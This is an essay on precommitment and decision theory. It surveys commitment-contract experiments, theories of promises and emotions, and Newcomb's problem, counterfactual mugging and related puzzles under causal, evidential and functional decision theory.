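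The researchers showed some participants their past attendance and told them, truthfully, that members of the gym tend to overestimate how often they will go. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, reports that this lowered acceptance of the "more visits" contracts by 8 percentage points. The researchers estimate that participants had an average discount factor of 0.55 but believed it was 0.84. If the gym-goer believed hers was 0.84, she would expect to go on Wednesday without any fine.

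Random assignment to the 12-visit contract raised gym attendance at least as much among people who did not want it (4.0 more visits over four weeks) as among those who did (3.5 more). But 35 percent of those who took up a contract missed the target, and others crammed their visits in at the end. Weighing the lost money and wasted effort against the health benefits, the researchers estimate that taking a contract left people $8 to $19 worse off on average. A small payment for every visit would have raised attendance by the same amount with a smaller loss to society.

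Two other trials let people stake money on their own behaviour. In *Put a bet on it*, Spika, Wickström Östervall and colleagues (2024) studied 1,629 members of a Stockholm gym. The members chose their own targets, and one group could also stake their own money. In *Appointments*, Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,232 men at bars in Zomba, Malawi, and let some of them stake $1.38, most of a day's average income, on going for an HIV test.

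| Trial | Share who accepted | Average effect | Share who then failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| John: savings plan with a penalty | 27% | Savings up 429 pesos | 55% |
| Carrera and colleagues: $80 for at least 12 gym visits | 49% | 3.5 more visits in four weeks | 35% |
| Spika and colleagues: own money on gym visits | 41% | Visits up 21% | About 80% |
| Derksen and colleagues: own money on an HIV test | About 50% | Testing up 8 points, from 11% | 59% |

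The 80 percent in the Stockholm row covers everyone in that group who accepted a contract, including those who added no money. A contract without a stake raised visits by 8 percent, so part of the effect came from the pledge itself.

People can benefit from a commitment even when they miss its target. A member who aims for 16 visits and manages 12 may be healthier and quite content, even after losing the stake. For this reason, John warns against equating completion with benefit. The men in Malawi who staked money and never went for the test got no such partial benefit.

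Strotz wondered why people do not bind themselves more often. A recent trial suggests that many see no need to, even when binding would help them. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 4,500 borrowers in Mexico City who had pawned valuables, mostly gold. On average, borrowers put their chance of getting the item back at 92 percent, but 44 percent of the lender's loans ended in default. The researchers randomly required some borrowers to pay in monthly instalments, with a small fee for late payment, and let others choose whether to. The requirement cut defaults by 17.5 percent and borrowing costs by 19 percent, but only 11 percent of those given the choice chose instalments. Borrowers who would have declined instalments saved at least as much as the average borrower when required to use them. Overconfidence is the most likely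 explanation, although the researchers' survey measure of it did not predict who chose instalments.

In Malawi, letting men book a clinic appointment and phoning them two days beforehand raised testing by 16 percentage points, twice the effect of a stake. Adding a stake to the appointment made hardly any further difference. The reminder helped, but among the men who got one and went for a test, 67 percent went on the exact day of their appointment, even though the clinics had no queues for them to skip by booking. Derksen and colleagues think the men felt bound because somebody was expecting them.

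### The right to be sued

When people make a commitment to someone else, that person has to judge in advance whether they will keep it. Courts make this easier, which is why Schelling described a corporation's "right" to be sued as the power to make a promise. A lender who can sue doesn't have to know whether the borrower is honest, only that the borrower has assets and that a court would seize them.

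A person whom nobody can sue can have trouble making promises that others will rely on. In many legal systems a minor can cancel most contracts, which protects children from bad bargains but also prevents a trustworthy sixteen-year-old from borrowing money on their signature alone. Parfit's hitchhiker, who is stranded in the desert and must convince a driver that he will pay for the ride once he reaches town, has the same problem.

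Even where courts exist, they cannot enforce every promise. The injured party must be able to prove the breach, find the other party, and recover more than the suit costs. Many everyday promises don't meet all of these conditions, but people still make and accept them.

### People whom others can partly read

When no court can enforce a promise, its value depends on how well the other party can judge the person making it. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier supposes that people are translucent, meaning that others can tell whether they are disposed to cooperate more accurately than by guessing, but not with certainty. Translucency lies between transparency, where everyone would know whether a partner was going to cooperate, and opacity, where nobody could tell.

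He compares two kinds of people. A *straightforward maximiser* always does what pays best at the moment. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with anyone she takes to be another constrained maximiser, and otherwise refuses. In his example, exploiting a cooperator is worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, mutual refusal 1/3, and being the victim 0. Three quantities decide which kind does better:

- *r* is the share of constrained maximisers in the population;
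- *p* is the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate;
- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for her own kind, so that he exploits her.

When two people both refuse to cooperate, each gets a payoff of 1/3. Compared with that baseline, a constrained maximiser gains 1/3 whenever she meets and recognises another constrained maximiser, and loses 1/3 whenever somebody exploits her. A straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 whenever he fools someone.

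```
Constrained:      1/3 + (1/3)·r·p - (1/3)·(1 - r)·q
Straightforward:  1/3 + (2/3)·r·q

Constrained does better when  p/q > 1 + 1/r
```

If half the population is constrained, *p* has to be more than three times *q*. If nine in ten are, *p* has to be a little more than twice *q*. The disposition to keep agreements benefits people only if they are good enough at telling honest partners from dishonest ones, and they need to be better at it when fewer partners are honest.

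### Anger and guilt

Gauthier's constrained maximisers keep agreements because they think it rational. Hirshleifer (1987), in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, and Frank (1988), in *Passions Within Reason*, argue that emotions can lead people to keep agreements without any theory of rationality.

Frank imagines a man with a $200 briefcase that someone might steal. Pressing charges would cost the man $300 in lost earnings, so a thief who thinks he is coolly self-interested can steal it without fear of prosecution. If the thief knows that the theft would make the man angry enough to go to court whatever the cost, he won't steal the briefcase, and the man will never have to go. Guilt works the same way for promises. If a hitchhiker promises a driver $1,000 for a ride to the city, and would feel worse about cheating the driver than about losing the money, she will pay when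 she arrives because she will prefer to.

Unlike resolve, anger and guilt change how much each outcome is worth to a person when they choose. They can therefore lead someone to carry out a threat after it has failed, when a rational person applying Gauthier's test would drop it. The angry man goes to court even though he would have been better off if he had never cared.

Emotions protect a person only if others can tell in advance that the person will feel them, and dishonest people would gain by faking them. Frank argues that some signs of feeling, such as blushing and certain facial movements, are hard to produce at will, though he does not think they are perfect. If everyone were honest, nobody would bother to check for these signs, and any cheat who appeared would prosper. As cheats became common, checking would become worthwhile again. He therefore expects honest and dishonest people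 to coexist.

### Promises in the laboratory

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, tested whether promises work when no court can enforce them and nobody can detect a breach. Two strangers play a game once, anonymously. The first can opt out, which gives each player $5, or opt in and leave the decision to the second. The second can then keep $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gives the first $12 with probability 5/6 and nothing otherwise. A first player who ends up with nothing cannot tell whether the partner was selfish or the roll was unlucky.

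The first player can take a safe $5 or opt in, which returns $10 on average if the second player rolls and nothing otherwise. Opting in therefore has the higher average return only if the chance of a roll is above one half. Without messages, 44 percent of second players chose to roll, so opting in returned about $4.40 on average, but 56 percent of first players still opted in. When second players could first send a written message, many promised to roll. In that version, 67 percent of second players chose to roll, 74 percent of first players opted in, and opting in returned about $6.70 on average.

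The researchers attribute the result to guilt. Second players were more likely to roll if they thought their partner expected them to, as if they disliked letting someone down. A promise raises the partner's expectations, so the second player would feel guiltier about not rolling.

In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) separated this explanation from a simpler one, that people care about keeping their word. Pairs exchanged messages before playing a similar game. Vanberg then gave some of the deciding players a new partner, who had received a promise from somebody else and did not know about the switch. The deciding player could read the new partner's earlier conversation. The new partner had the same expectations as the old one, but they were based on someone else's promise. Deciding players rolled in 73 percent of cases when they had made the promise themselves, and in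 only 54 percent when someone else had made it. If guilt about disappointed expectations fully explained why people keep promises, the two figures should have been about the same.

In *Promises and Expectations*, Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) varied how much the receiver of a promise could reasonably count on it, and found that people kept their promises more often when the receiver was counting on them more. The wording also matters, since Charness and Dufwenberg later found that a ready-made promise had a much weaker effect than a message people could write freely.

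These experiments show that an unenforceable promise can have value, but its effect is limited. Even with free messages, a third of second players kept the $14, though doing so gained them only $4 more.

### Telling who will cooperate

Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation*, tested whether people can predict who will cooperate. Groups of three strangers talked for half an hour, then each person played a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two and predicted what each would do. In this game, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Players cooperated 74 percent of the time. Of the partners they expected to cooperate, 81 percent did. Of those they expected to defect, 57 percent defected, more than twice the overall rate.

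People can clearly read one another to some extent, but a rough check suggests they don't do it well enough for Gauthier's purposes. The check is possible because the payoffs ($3, $2, $1 and nothing) have the same proportions as those in his example. The percentages imply that people correctly identified about 89 percent of cooperators, but also mistook about 60 percent of defectors for cooperators. If two cooperators judge each other independently, *p* is about 0.79 and *q* about 0.60, a ratio of 1.3. With 74 percent cooperators, Gauthier's condition requires a ratio of about 2.4. At this level of skill, a constrained maximiser would earn about $1.43 a game and a straightforward one about $1.88.

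The result depends on the gains from cooperation. If mutual cooperation paid $2.70 and mutual defection $0.30, a ratio of about 1.2 would be enough, and the constrained maximiser would earn more. So translucency can make honesty more profitable, but only where cooperation is worth nearly as much as successful cheating.

Many people get less than half an hour of conversation before deciding whether to trust someone. Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, showed laboratory subjects a television game in which two contestants decide whether to share a prize or try to grab it. The subjects rightly expected contestants who volunteered a promise to be more likely to share. But on average, they rated contestants who shared as only 7 percentage points more likely to do so than contestants who did not.

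*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) covers lies in general. It pooled results from more than 24,000 judges and found that they were right 54 percent of the time. They recognised 61 percent of true statements as true and 47 percent of lies as lies. The driver in the desert detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. If the driver were only as accurate as these judges, a hitchhiker who would pay would still do better than one who would not. Her average loss would be about $391,000 rather than $470,000, because her life is worth so much more than the fare. Judging hitchhikers would help the driver much less. If half of all hitchhikers would pay, then so would about 54 percent of the ones the driver believed.

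### When the stakes are high

Most laboratory promises put only a few dollars at risk, but game shows let researchers see how people behave when the stakes are higher. In the British programme *Golden Balls*, two contestants discuss a jackpot and then secretly choose "split" or "steal". If both split, they share the money. If only one steals, that person takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) found in *Split or Steal?* that 53 percent of contestants chose "split", with jackpots averaging over $20,000.

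Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019), in *Malleable Lies*, found that contestants who explicitly and unconditionally said they would split were more likely to do it than those who hinted at it or added an "if". People who mean to steal seem to prefer statements that they can later defend as not quite false. Listeners can use this pattern to judge a promise, but a contestant who knows about it can make an unconditional promise and still steal.

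Behavior on a television show is a poor guide to what the hitchhiker in the desert would do, however. Producers select the contestants, who make their choice in front of friends, employers and a national audience, so breaking a promise may have worse consequences for them than the size of the prize suggests. The hitchhiker's only witness is a driver she will never see again. An average is also weak evidence about a particular stranger with no record of kept or broken promises, and someone who has kept every small promise may never have faced a large temptation.

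Threats that rest on anger seem to weaken as they become more expensive to carry out. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other can accept the offer or reject it and leave both with nothing. People often reject insulting offers even though they lose money by doing so, as Frank's theory predicts angry people will. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, ran the game in Indian villages with sums ranging from 20 to 20,000 rupees. People were less likely to reject equally lopsided offers when the sums were larger, and they rejected almost none at the highest stakes. Someone who would give up an hour's pay out of anger may therefore back down if carrying out the threat would cost a year's income.

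## Is one-boxing a kind of precommitment?

In Newcomb's problem, as in Parfit's hitchhiker, how well a person does depends on what someone else expects her to do. Suppose Dana stands in front of two boxes. The open one contains $1,000, and the closed one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the closed box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor who has been right 99 percent of the time has already forecast her choice and left. The predictor put the million in the closed box if the forecast was that Dana would one-box, and left it empty otherwise. Dana knows all this except the forecast.

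The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. According to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), he found two arguments that both seem valid. One is that people who take only the closed box usually find a million dollars in it. The other is that the contents of the boxes are already fixed, so taking both yields $1,000 more than taking the closed box alone, whatever is in it. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) writes that 57 years of debate have not produced a consensus.

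One-boxers seem to get the rewards of precommitment without binding themselves to anything. If they can do this rationally, some of the devices described so far are unnecessary.

### What each theory recommends

If Dana follows CDT, she considers only what her choice can cause. Let *p* be her probability that the closed box is full. Nothing she does now can change *p*, so one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of *p*, so she takes both boxes. The predictor usually foresees this, so she usually leaves with $1,000.

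Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act that would be the best news, given how acts and outcomes are correlated. An EDT agent uses a different probability for each act, because her choice is evidence about the forecast:

```
One-box:   0.99 × $1,000,000            = $990,000
Two-box:   0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000   =  $11,000
```

She one-boxes, even though she agrees that this cannot put money in the box.

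Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. *Functional Decision Theory* compares Dana and the predictor's model of Dana to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. It would be odd to imagine one giving a different sum while the other still gave 7336. Similarly, when an FDT agent imagines two-boxing, she also imagines that the predictor foresaw it and left the box empty. She therefore compares an expected $990,000 for one-boxing with $11,000 for two-boxing, and one-boxes.

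EDT and FDT give different advice when a correlation has nothing to do with anyone predicting the agent. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives most of them cancer. An EDT agent refuses to smoke, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke, because their decision doesn't affect whether they have the lesion. (Some versions of EDT avoid this result, but they also recommend two-boxing.) So an FDT agent needs to consider how the predictor works. If the predictor based its forecast only on Dana's birthplace, the forecast, like the lesion, wouldn't depend on her decision, and she would take both boxes.

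### Before and after the prediction

Suppose Dana follows CDT and hears about the boxes a day before the predictor studies her. She could sign a contract with a ruinous penalty for touching the open box. Signing would cause the predictor to expect one-boxing and so to put the million in the box. With the contract, she can expect $990,000. Without it, she will take both boxes when the time comes and can expect only $11,000. A CDT agent should therefore pay up to $979,000 for the contract.

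Once the predictor has left, she should pay nothing for it. If she has already signed, she would pay up to $1,000 to be released, since she could then take the open box as well. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an article from an online reference site, gives an example of this reversal. At 7 a.m. a CDT agent pays an assistant to stand by with a gun and threaten to shoot her if she takes the open box. At 8 a.m., after the prediction, she pays $100 to send the assistant away, even if she believes that the predictor foresaw the payment and left the closed box empty. The arrangement works only if she cannot buy her way out, just as the bet made by Schelling's house buyer was useless if the seller could get it cancelled.

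The contract can be worth having even if the predictor is often wrong. With these prizes, and equal error rates for one-boxers and two-boxers, it has some value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 percent. If the predictor is 54 percent accurate, as ordinary people are at telling lies from truths, a CDT agent should pay up to $79,000 for the contract.

*Functional Decision Theory* uses an offer to bind an agent's choice to show how Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking case. A CDT agent would gladly accept a device that made her one-box, provided it took effect before the prediction, because the predictor responds to what she is going to do. She would turn down a device that stopped her smoking, because it would not change whether she has the lesion.

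EDT and FDT agents don't need the contract in Newcomb's problem, since they will one-box anyway. Their one-boxing isn't a precommitment either, because at the time of choosing they can still take the open box without penalty.

An EDT agent needs a precommitment device if the closed box is transparent. Once she can see the million, taking both boxes is no longer evidence that the closed box is empty, so she takes both. A predictor who expects this will leave the closed box empty, so she would pay beforehand for a binding contract or a blindfold. Similarly, an EDT agent who has reached the city does not pay Parfit's driver, because she already knows he gave her the ride. An FDT agent one-boxes even when she can see the million, and she pays the driver.

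### Is CDT with precommitment enough?

A defender of CDT can accept all these figures and still see no reason to give up the theory. Under CDT, people should bind themselves whenever doing so would cause a better result, so they can get the million if they act before the prediction. They do not need to know which predictor they will meet, because they can bind themselves to one-box in every Newcomb problem whose prediction has not yet been made. Nor does the defender have to believe that giving up the $1,000 does any good after the prediction.

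CDT also avoids a difficulty in FDT. If Dana's decision procedure outputs "take both", it does so as a matter of logic, just as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336. To compare options, an FDT agent must reason about what would follow if its procedure had a different output, even though that is logically impossible. *Functional Decision Theory* says the theory's main drawback relative to CDT is that it lacks a satisfactory account of such reasoning.

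On this defence, a rational person may well one-box, but she never makes that decision at the boxes. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, says that binding turns one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan. He noticed that few of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class reasoned as evidential decision theory recommends. Many argued that committing to one-box would make the million likely, an argument that is most convincing if the commitment comes before the prediction.

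The defence does not cover people who get no chance to bind themselves. In the usual version of the story, Dana first hears about the boxes when she is standing in front of them. She has no contract and no assistant, so adding precommitment to CDT does not change its recommendation. Precommitment also takes foresight and often money, or else a resolve that people keep only some of the time.

A prediction may also come before the agent has thought of binding herself. If the predictor studied Dana last month and she first reads about Newcomb's problem today, she can prepare for future predictors but not for this one. This is true even if the predictor foresaw that she would read about the problem and bind herself, because binding herself today cannot cause a forecast made last month.

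Binding can fail to help even when the other party has not yet acted, if that party relies on old information. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) shows this with a case called Retro Blackmail. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI system's original code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays $100 million to stop it. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the system will pay. After the researcher has taken the copy, but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the system gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it can never pay.

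It would be better off as the kind of system that takes this chance. The researcher could then work out from the old code that it would rewrite itself and refuse to pay, and would not release the virus. But a system that follows CDT reasons that the forecast comes from the copy, which nothing it does now can affect:

- If the copy leads the researcher to expect a refusal, there will be no virus, and the rewrite is pointless.
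- If the copy leads the researcher to expect payment, the virus will come, and a system that cannot pay will lose $150 million instead of $100 million.

So the system leaves its code unchanged, and the researcher, who can foresee this too, releases the virus and collects the money. If the system were certain the forecast was that it would pay, it would even give up $49 million to avoid rewriting its code.

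A CDT theorist can say that the system made no mistake, since nothing it could have done would have caused the researcher to expect anything else. According to *Functional Decision Theory*, the philosophers Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that a rational agent's advice to herself can change over time in this way. Retro Blackmail doesn't refute them, because their dispute with their critics is about whether only causes should count. But it does show that "CDT with precommitment" earns less than FDT unless the agent has a reliable device, can afford it, and uses it before the other party collects the information used to make the forecast.

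### Son of CDT

An agent that can rewrite its own decision rule can precommit more thoroughly than it could with a contract. Supporters of FDT have worked out that a CDT agent with this ability would turn itself into what they call "Son of CDT", rather than the FDT agent one might expect.

Soares and Fallenstein start with an agent that is about to play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before the copying, CDT recommends that the agent rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. The rewrite therefore causes both to cooperate and raises the agent's payoff from 1 to 2. If the agent can rewrite itself only after the copying, CDT recommends against it, because the rewrite can no longer affect the copy and defecting gets the agent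 1 more whatever the copy does. The agent's goals are the same at both times, and in both cases the copy will make the same choice as the agent.

A CDT agent therefore rewrites itself to consider only the forecasts and copies that its rewrite can influence. In Arbital's example, the agent rewrites itself at 7 a.m. and plays the game at 9 a.m. The table shows what each agent does when the predictor's information dates from 6 a.m. or 8 a.m.

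| | Predictor scanned the agent at 6 a.m. | Predictor scanned the agent at 8 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| **CDT, no rewrite** | Takes both boxes | Takes both boxes |
| **Son of CDT** | Takes both boxes | Takes one box |
| **FDT** | Takes one box | Takes one box |

The predictor with the earlier scan can be just as accurate, since it can predict that the agent will rewrite itself and what the new rule will be. dxu, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, makes the same point about two people who reach a new decision theory by talking. They would one-box only if the predictor made its forecast after their talk, even if it had known beforehand how the talk would end.

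The limit depends on cause and effect, not clock time. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the moment when the CDT agent produces the new code as having "magical significance" for the new agent. Any agents that the new agent builds will treat the same moment as special. The limit is therefore permanent, although it matters less as old scans and copies go out of use.

Supporters of FDT take this as evidence against CDT, because they think a correct theory of rational choice would tell its followers to keep using it. CDT fails that test whenever its followers expect to meet predictors. But passing the test does not show that a theory is correct. Arbital points out that a rule of picking whichever option comes first in the alphabet would also pass, since "alphabetical" comes before "causal".

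### Were one-boxers committed all along?

We have so far assumed a sharp line between binding oneself before the prediction and deciding after it. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that most people draw this line in the wrong place and that causal decision theorists should one-box. He had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976, but came to think that two-boxers who complain that the predictor rewards irrationality are making excuses for a poor account of rationality.

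Spohn separates the decision from the act that carries it out. In the toxin puzzle, Carla's decision to drink would cause both the scanner's reading and the drinking. If she evaluates the decision and not just the drinking, the money is one of its effects, so under CDT she should decide to drink. Spohn thinks Newcomb's problem can have the same structure, with an early decision to one-box causing both the forecast and the later act, so that no cause has to run backwards in time.

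In one version of the smoking story, a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, so someone who has the desire may as well smoke. In another version, the desire itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking. Then it would be best not to have the desire at all, and a rational person would neither want to smoke nor do it. Spohn thinks the decision to two-box is like the harmful desire in the second version.

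In the toxin puzzle, Carla has to decide early, but Dana hears about the boxes only after the prediction. Spohn suggests that Dana may have been "committed to one-box all along" and finds this out by thinking about it. He compares such a commitment to believing that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem.

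Spohn's argument has a serious weakness, because it helps only someone who had already decided to one-box. If Dana was committed before the prediction, the million is probably there and she has nothing left to decide. If she was not, her decision comes too late to affect the prediction, and by Spohn's own reasoning she should take both boxes. His one-boxing is also a form of precommitment by resolve, since he says that being decided includes refusing to reconsider and even rules out the thought that one might. Someone who does reconsider at the boxes, while still following CDT, will take the extra $1,000. Spohn therefore shows only that CDT supports deciding to one-box before the prediction.

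In a looser sense, anybody who makes a choice was "implicitly" precommitted to it. If Dana's character and habits of thought settle what she will do, then it was already true yesterday that she would one-box, which is all the predictor needs. But in this sense two-boxers were also precommitted to two-boxing, and everyone was precommitted to what they ate for breakfast. The word would no longer distinguish people who signed a contract from people who did not, and only the contract explains why a CDT agent would leave the open box behind.

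### Newcomb's Revenge

One argument for becoming a one-boxer now, before meeting any predictors, is that they reward people for what they are disposed to do. Schwarz objects that this argument considers only one sort of predictor. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, Dana again faces an open box with $1,000 and a closed one. This time a demon has tried to find out what she would do in the *original* problem. The demon has left the closed box empty if she would one-box there, and has put in $1 million if she would two-box.

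Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, and FDT agents do. But if the demon makes no mistakes, people who would one-box in the original problem get $1,000, and people who would two-box get $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think this demon is more far-fetched than Newcomb's predictor.

Which disposition pays better depends on how often each case comes up. If the demon is also 99 percent accurate, one-boxers can expect $990,000 in the original problem and $11,000 in the Revenge, while two-boxers can expect $11,000 in the original and $991,000 in the Revenge. One-boxers therefore do better overall if the original makes up more than about half of the cases. A CDT agent deciding whether to bind herself in advance has to estimate how often she will face each case. If she expected to meet mostly vengeful demons, she would bind herself to two-box.

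A reader replied to Schwarz that people constantly reward others for seeming trustworthy, while demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. That seems right, but situations that reward trustworthiness are not necessarily Newcomb problems. Another commenter pointed out that people also have ordinary reasons to cooperate, because they care about integrity, their reputation and one another. Neal argues that a predictor needs no fantastic powers to be just accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing, and that taking both boxes is rational in such realistic cases. Neal also thinks CDT gives the right answer in voting and the prisoner's dilemma, which others have treated as everyday versions of Newcomb's problem.

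The other common reply to Schwarz is that Newcomb's Revenge is unfair. Two-boxers have long said the same about the original Newcomb problem. Joyce imagines a two-boxer whose friend Irene has one-boxed and become rich. The two-boxer admits that she wishes she were Irene's type, but says she is wishing for Irene's options, not endorsing Irene's choice. She argues that she was never going to get more than $1,000, so she was right to take it.

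One-boxers answer that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what people will do, not to how they reason. Arbital contrasts the predictor with an alien who hits every CDT agent on the head with a sledgehammer, whatever she chooses. *Functional Decision Theory* calls a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. By this standard Newcomb's problem is fair and the Revenge is not, since the demon pays people for what they would do in a different problem. The paper grants that no decision theory is safe in such cases.

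This distinction is real. In the original problem, anyone who predictably takes one box will probably get the million, while nobody can improve their chances by how they behave in the Revenge. But a CDT theorist can make a similar complaint about the original, because nothing Dana does at the boxes can cause the million to be there. Each side calls a problem fair if the result depends only on things that its own theory takes into account.

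Supporters of FDT don't agree on which problems are fair. According to Arbital, FDT counts a problem as fair if it depends on how the agent is disposed to behave in any situation at all, which would make the Revenge fair too. An FDT agent who accepted this and expected mostly vengeful demons should two-box in the original problem, because a demon's forecast also depends on her decision procedure. So neither side can settle the argument by appealing to fairness. Schwarz is right that one-boxers do not do better in every possible world, but his example gives someone who expects never to meet his demon no reason to two-box.

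### Binding and one-boxing compared

Binding oneself to one-box and deciding to one-box at the last moment lead to the same act and, against the same predictor, the same average winnings, but they differ in other ways.

| | Binding beforehand | One-boxing with no device |
|---|---|---|
| **When does she decide?** | Before the prediction | At the boxes, after the prediction |
| **Does she lose an option?** | Yes, or she faces a penalty for using it | No, she can still take both boxes at no cost |
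| **What must the predictor know?** | That the device exists and will hold | How she reasons, well enough to forecast the result |
| **What if the predictor wrongly expects two-boxing?** | She gets nothing, and cannot take the $1,000 even if she learns of the error | She gets nothing, unless she learns of the error in time and then takes both |

Dana's choice is easier to predict if she binds herself with a device such as a contract. Anyone who can read the contract and trusts the courts can forecast what she will do under it, without any insight into her mind. But the predictor has to know about the contract. If the forecast is based only on Dana's history of two-boxing, the closed box will probably be empty, and a secret contract will cost her the $1,000 as well.

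If the predictor is 99 percent accurate, one in a hundred one-boxers opens an empty box, whether or not she bound herself. Suppose a friend looks inside beforehand and truthfully tells Dana that it is empty. If she has bound herself by removing the option of taking both boxes, she must leave the $1,000 behind. An EDT agent who hasn't bound herself takes it, because she already knows the closed box is empty and her choice gives her no further evidence about its contents. An FDT agent must first consider whether the forecast also depended on what she would do after hearing that the box was empty.

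## Should an agent act as it would have bound itself to act?

An FDT agent who hears that the closed box is empty might still leave the $1,000 in the open box, if doing so was part of the policy that looked best before she heard. Such an agent is updateless, meaning that she does what she would have committed herself to do, even if she never made the commitment. If this rule is sound, people can have the benefits of precommitment without a commitment device, a past resolution or any warning that they will need either.

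Updateless agents still use what they learn. A policy assigns an act to each thing they might find out, so what they learn determines which part of the policy applies. But they still compare policies by the probabilities they had before they learned it. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, and then tasted both kinds and preferred hummus, would have to choose avocado. Abram Demski, who works on updateless theories, replied that the best policy in advance is to choose whichever sandwich one turns out to prefer. The updateless rule and the ordinary one agree in this case, but they can disagree when what happens to an agent in one situation depends on what it would do in another.

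### Paying after the coin has landed

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post on LessWrong, describes such a case. A predictor whom Dana has every reason to trust tosses a fair coin. It lands tails, and the predictor asks her for $100. If it had landed heads, the predictor would have given her $10,000, but only if she would have paid the $100 after tails.

```
Policy of paying:     0.5 × $10,000 - 0.5 × $100  =  $4,950
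Policy of refusing:                                   $0
```

These figures assume the predictor never errs, but paying is the better policy in advance if the predictor is right more than 50.5 percent of the time. Before the toss, CDT and EDT agents would therefore sign a contract to pay, and would spend up to $4,950 to get it. After tails, an agent of either kind who had not signed would keep the $100. Nesov rules out the contract by having Dana first hear of the game after the coin has landed. The predictor will never make the offer again, so she can't be paying to build a reputation either.

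This is a harder test than Parfit's hitchhiker or Newcomb's problem. A hitchhiker who pays has been rescued, and a one-boxer usually gets a million dollars. If Dana pays, she loses $100 and gets nothing, because she would have benefited only if the coin had landed heads. Nesov adds a version in which the coin is deterministic and was always going to land tails.

Paying is easier to justify in a symmetric version of the game. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives Dana $10,000 if she would also have paid on the other result. People who pay always finish $9,900 ahead, and people who refuse always finish with nothing. An EDT agent has a reason to pay here without being updateless, because paying after tails is good evidence that she would have paid after heads. That makes the symmetric version closer to Newcomb's problem, and it leaves open whether Dana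 should pay when she can gain only in a situation she knows to be unreal.

### Eve and the apple

Academic philosophers came to the same question by studying agents who do badly because they cannot bind themselves. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within the hour. She may eat any finite number of pieces without penalty. If she eats infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden.

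Eve is better off taking the piece in front of her, whatever she does about the others. If she takes only finitely many others, she gets a little more apple at no risk, and if she takes infinitely many, she will lose the Garden anyway. So she takes every piece. In a version where the whole apple is worth 1 unit and expulsion is worth −10, she ends up at −9. Planning to stop after a million pieces doesn't help, because the same argument applies to the next piece. If she could bind herself to stop there, she would eat nearly the whole apple and stay in the Garden.

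Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists, accept that Eve is rationally required to take each piece if she is certain that none of her choices influences later ones. To make this easier to believe, they replace her with an endless row of advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. Adviser 37 wants the best for Eve but cannot affect what the others say, so he should tell her to take piece 37. They also refuse to add a rule that judges the whole sequence of choices, because a person only faces one decision at a time. In their view, people like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

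Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, calls the assumption behind this defence the Binding Principle. According to this principle, a bad result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham rejects it because a problem in which Eve can bind herself is a different problem, and her success there does not excuse the theory's advice when she cannot.

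He compares it with a case in which Death has predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will be waiting for him there. If the man could choose by tossing a coin that Death could not predict, he would survive half the time. That gives him a reason to want a coin, but it doesn't help us assess advice for a man who has none.

Meacham answers this excuse with cohesive decision theory, a rule that can save Eve without a device. An agent who follows it calculates the expected value of each complete strategy from her initial probabilities and values, then does what the best strategy prescribes for her present situation. Eve can always find a slightly better place to stop, so for her any strategy close enough to the best will do. The rule permits her to stop and stay in the Garden. Unlike McClennen's resolute chooser, she needs no prior plan or willpower.

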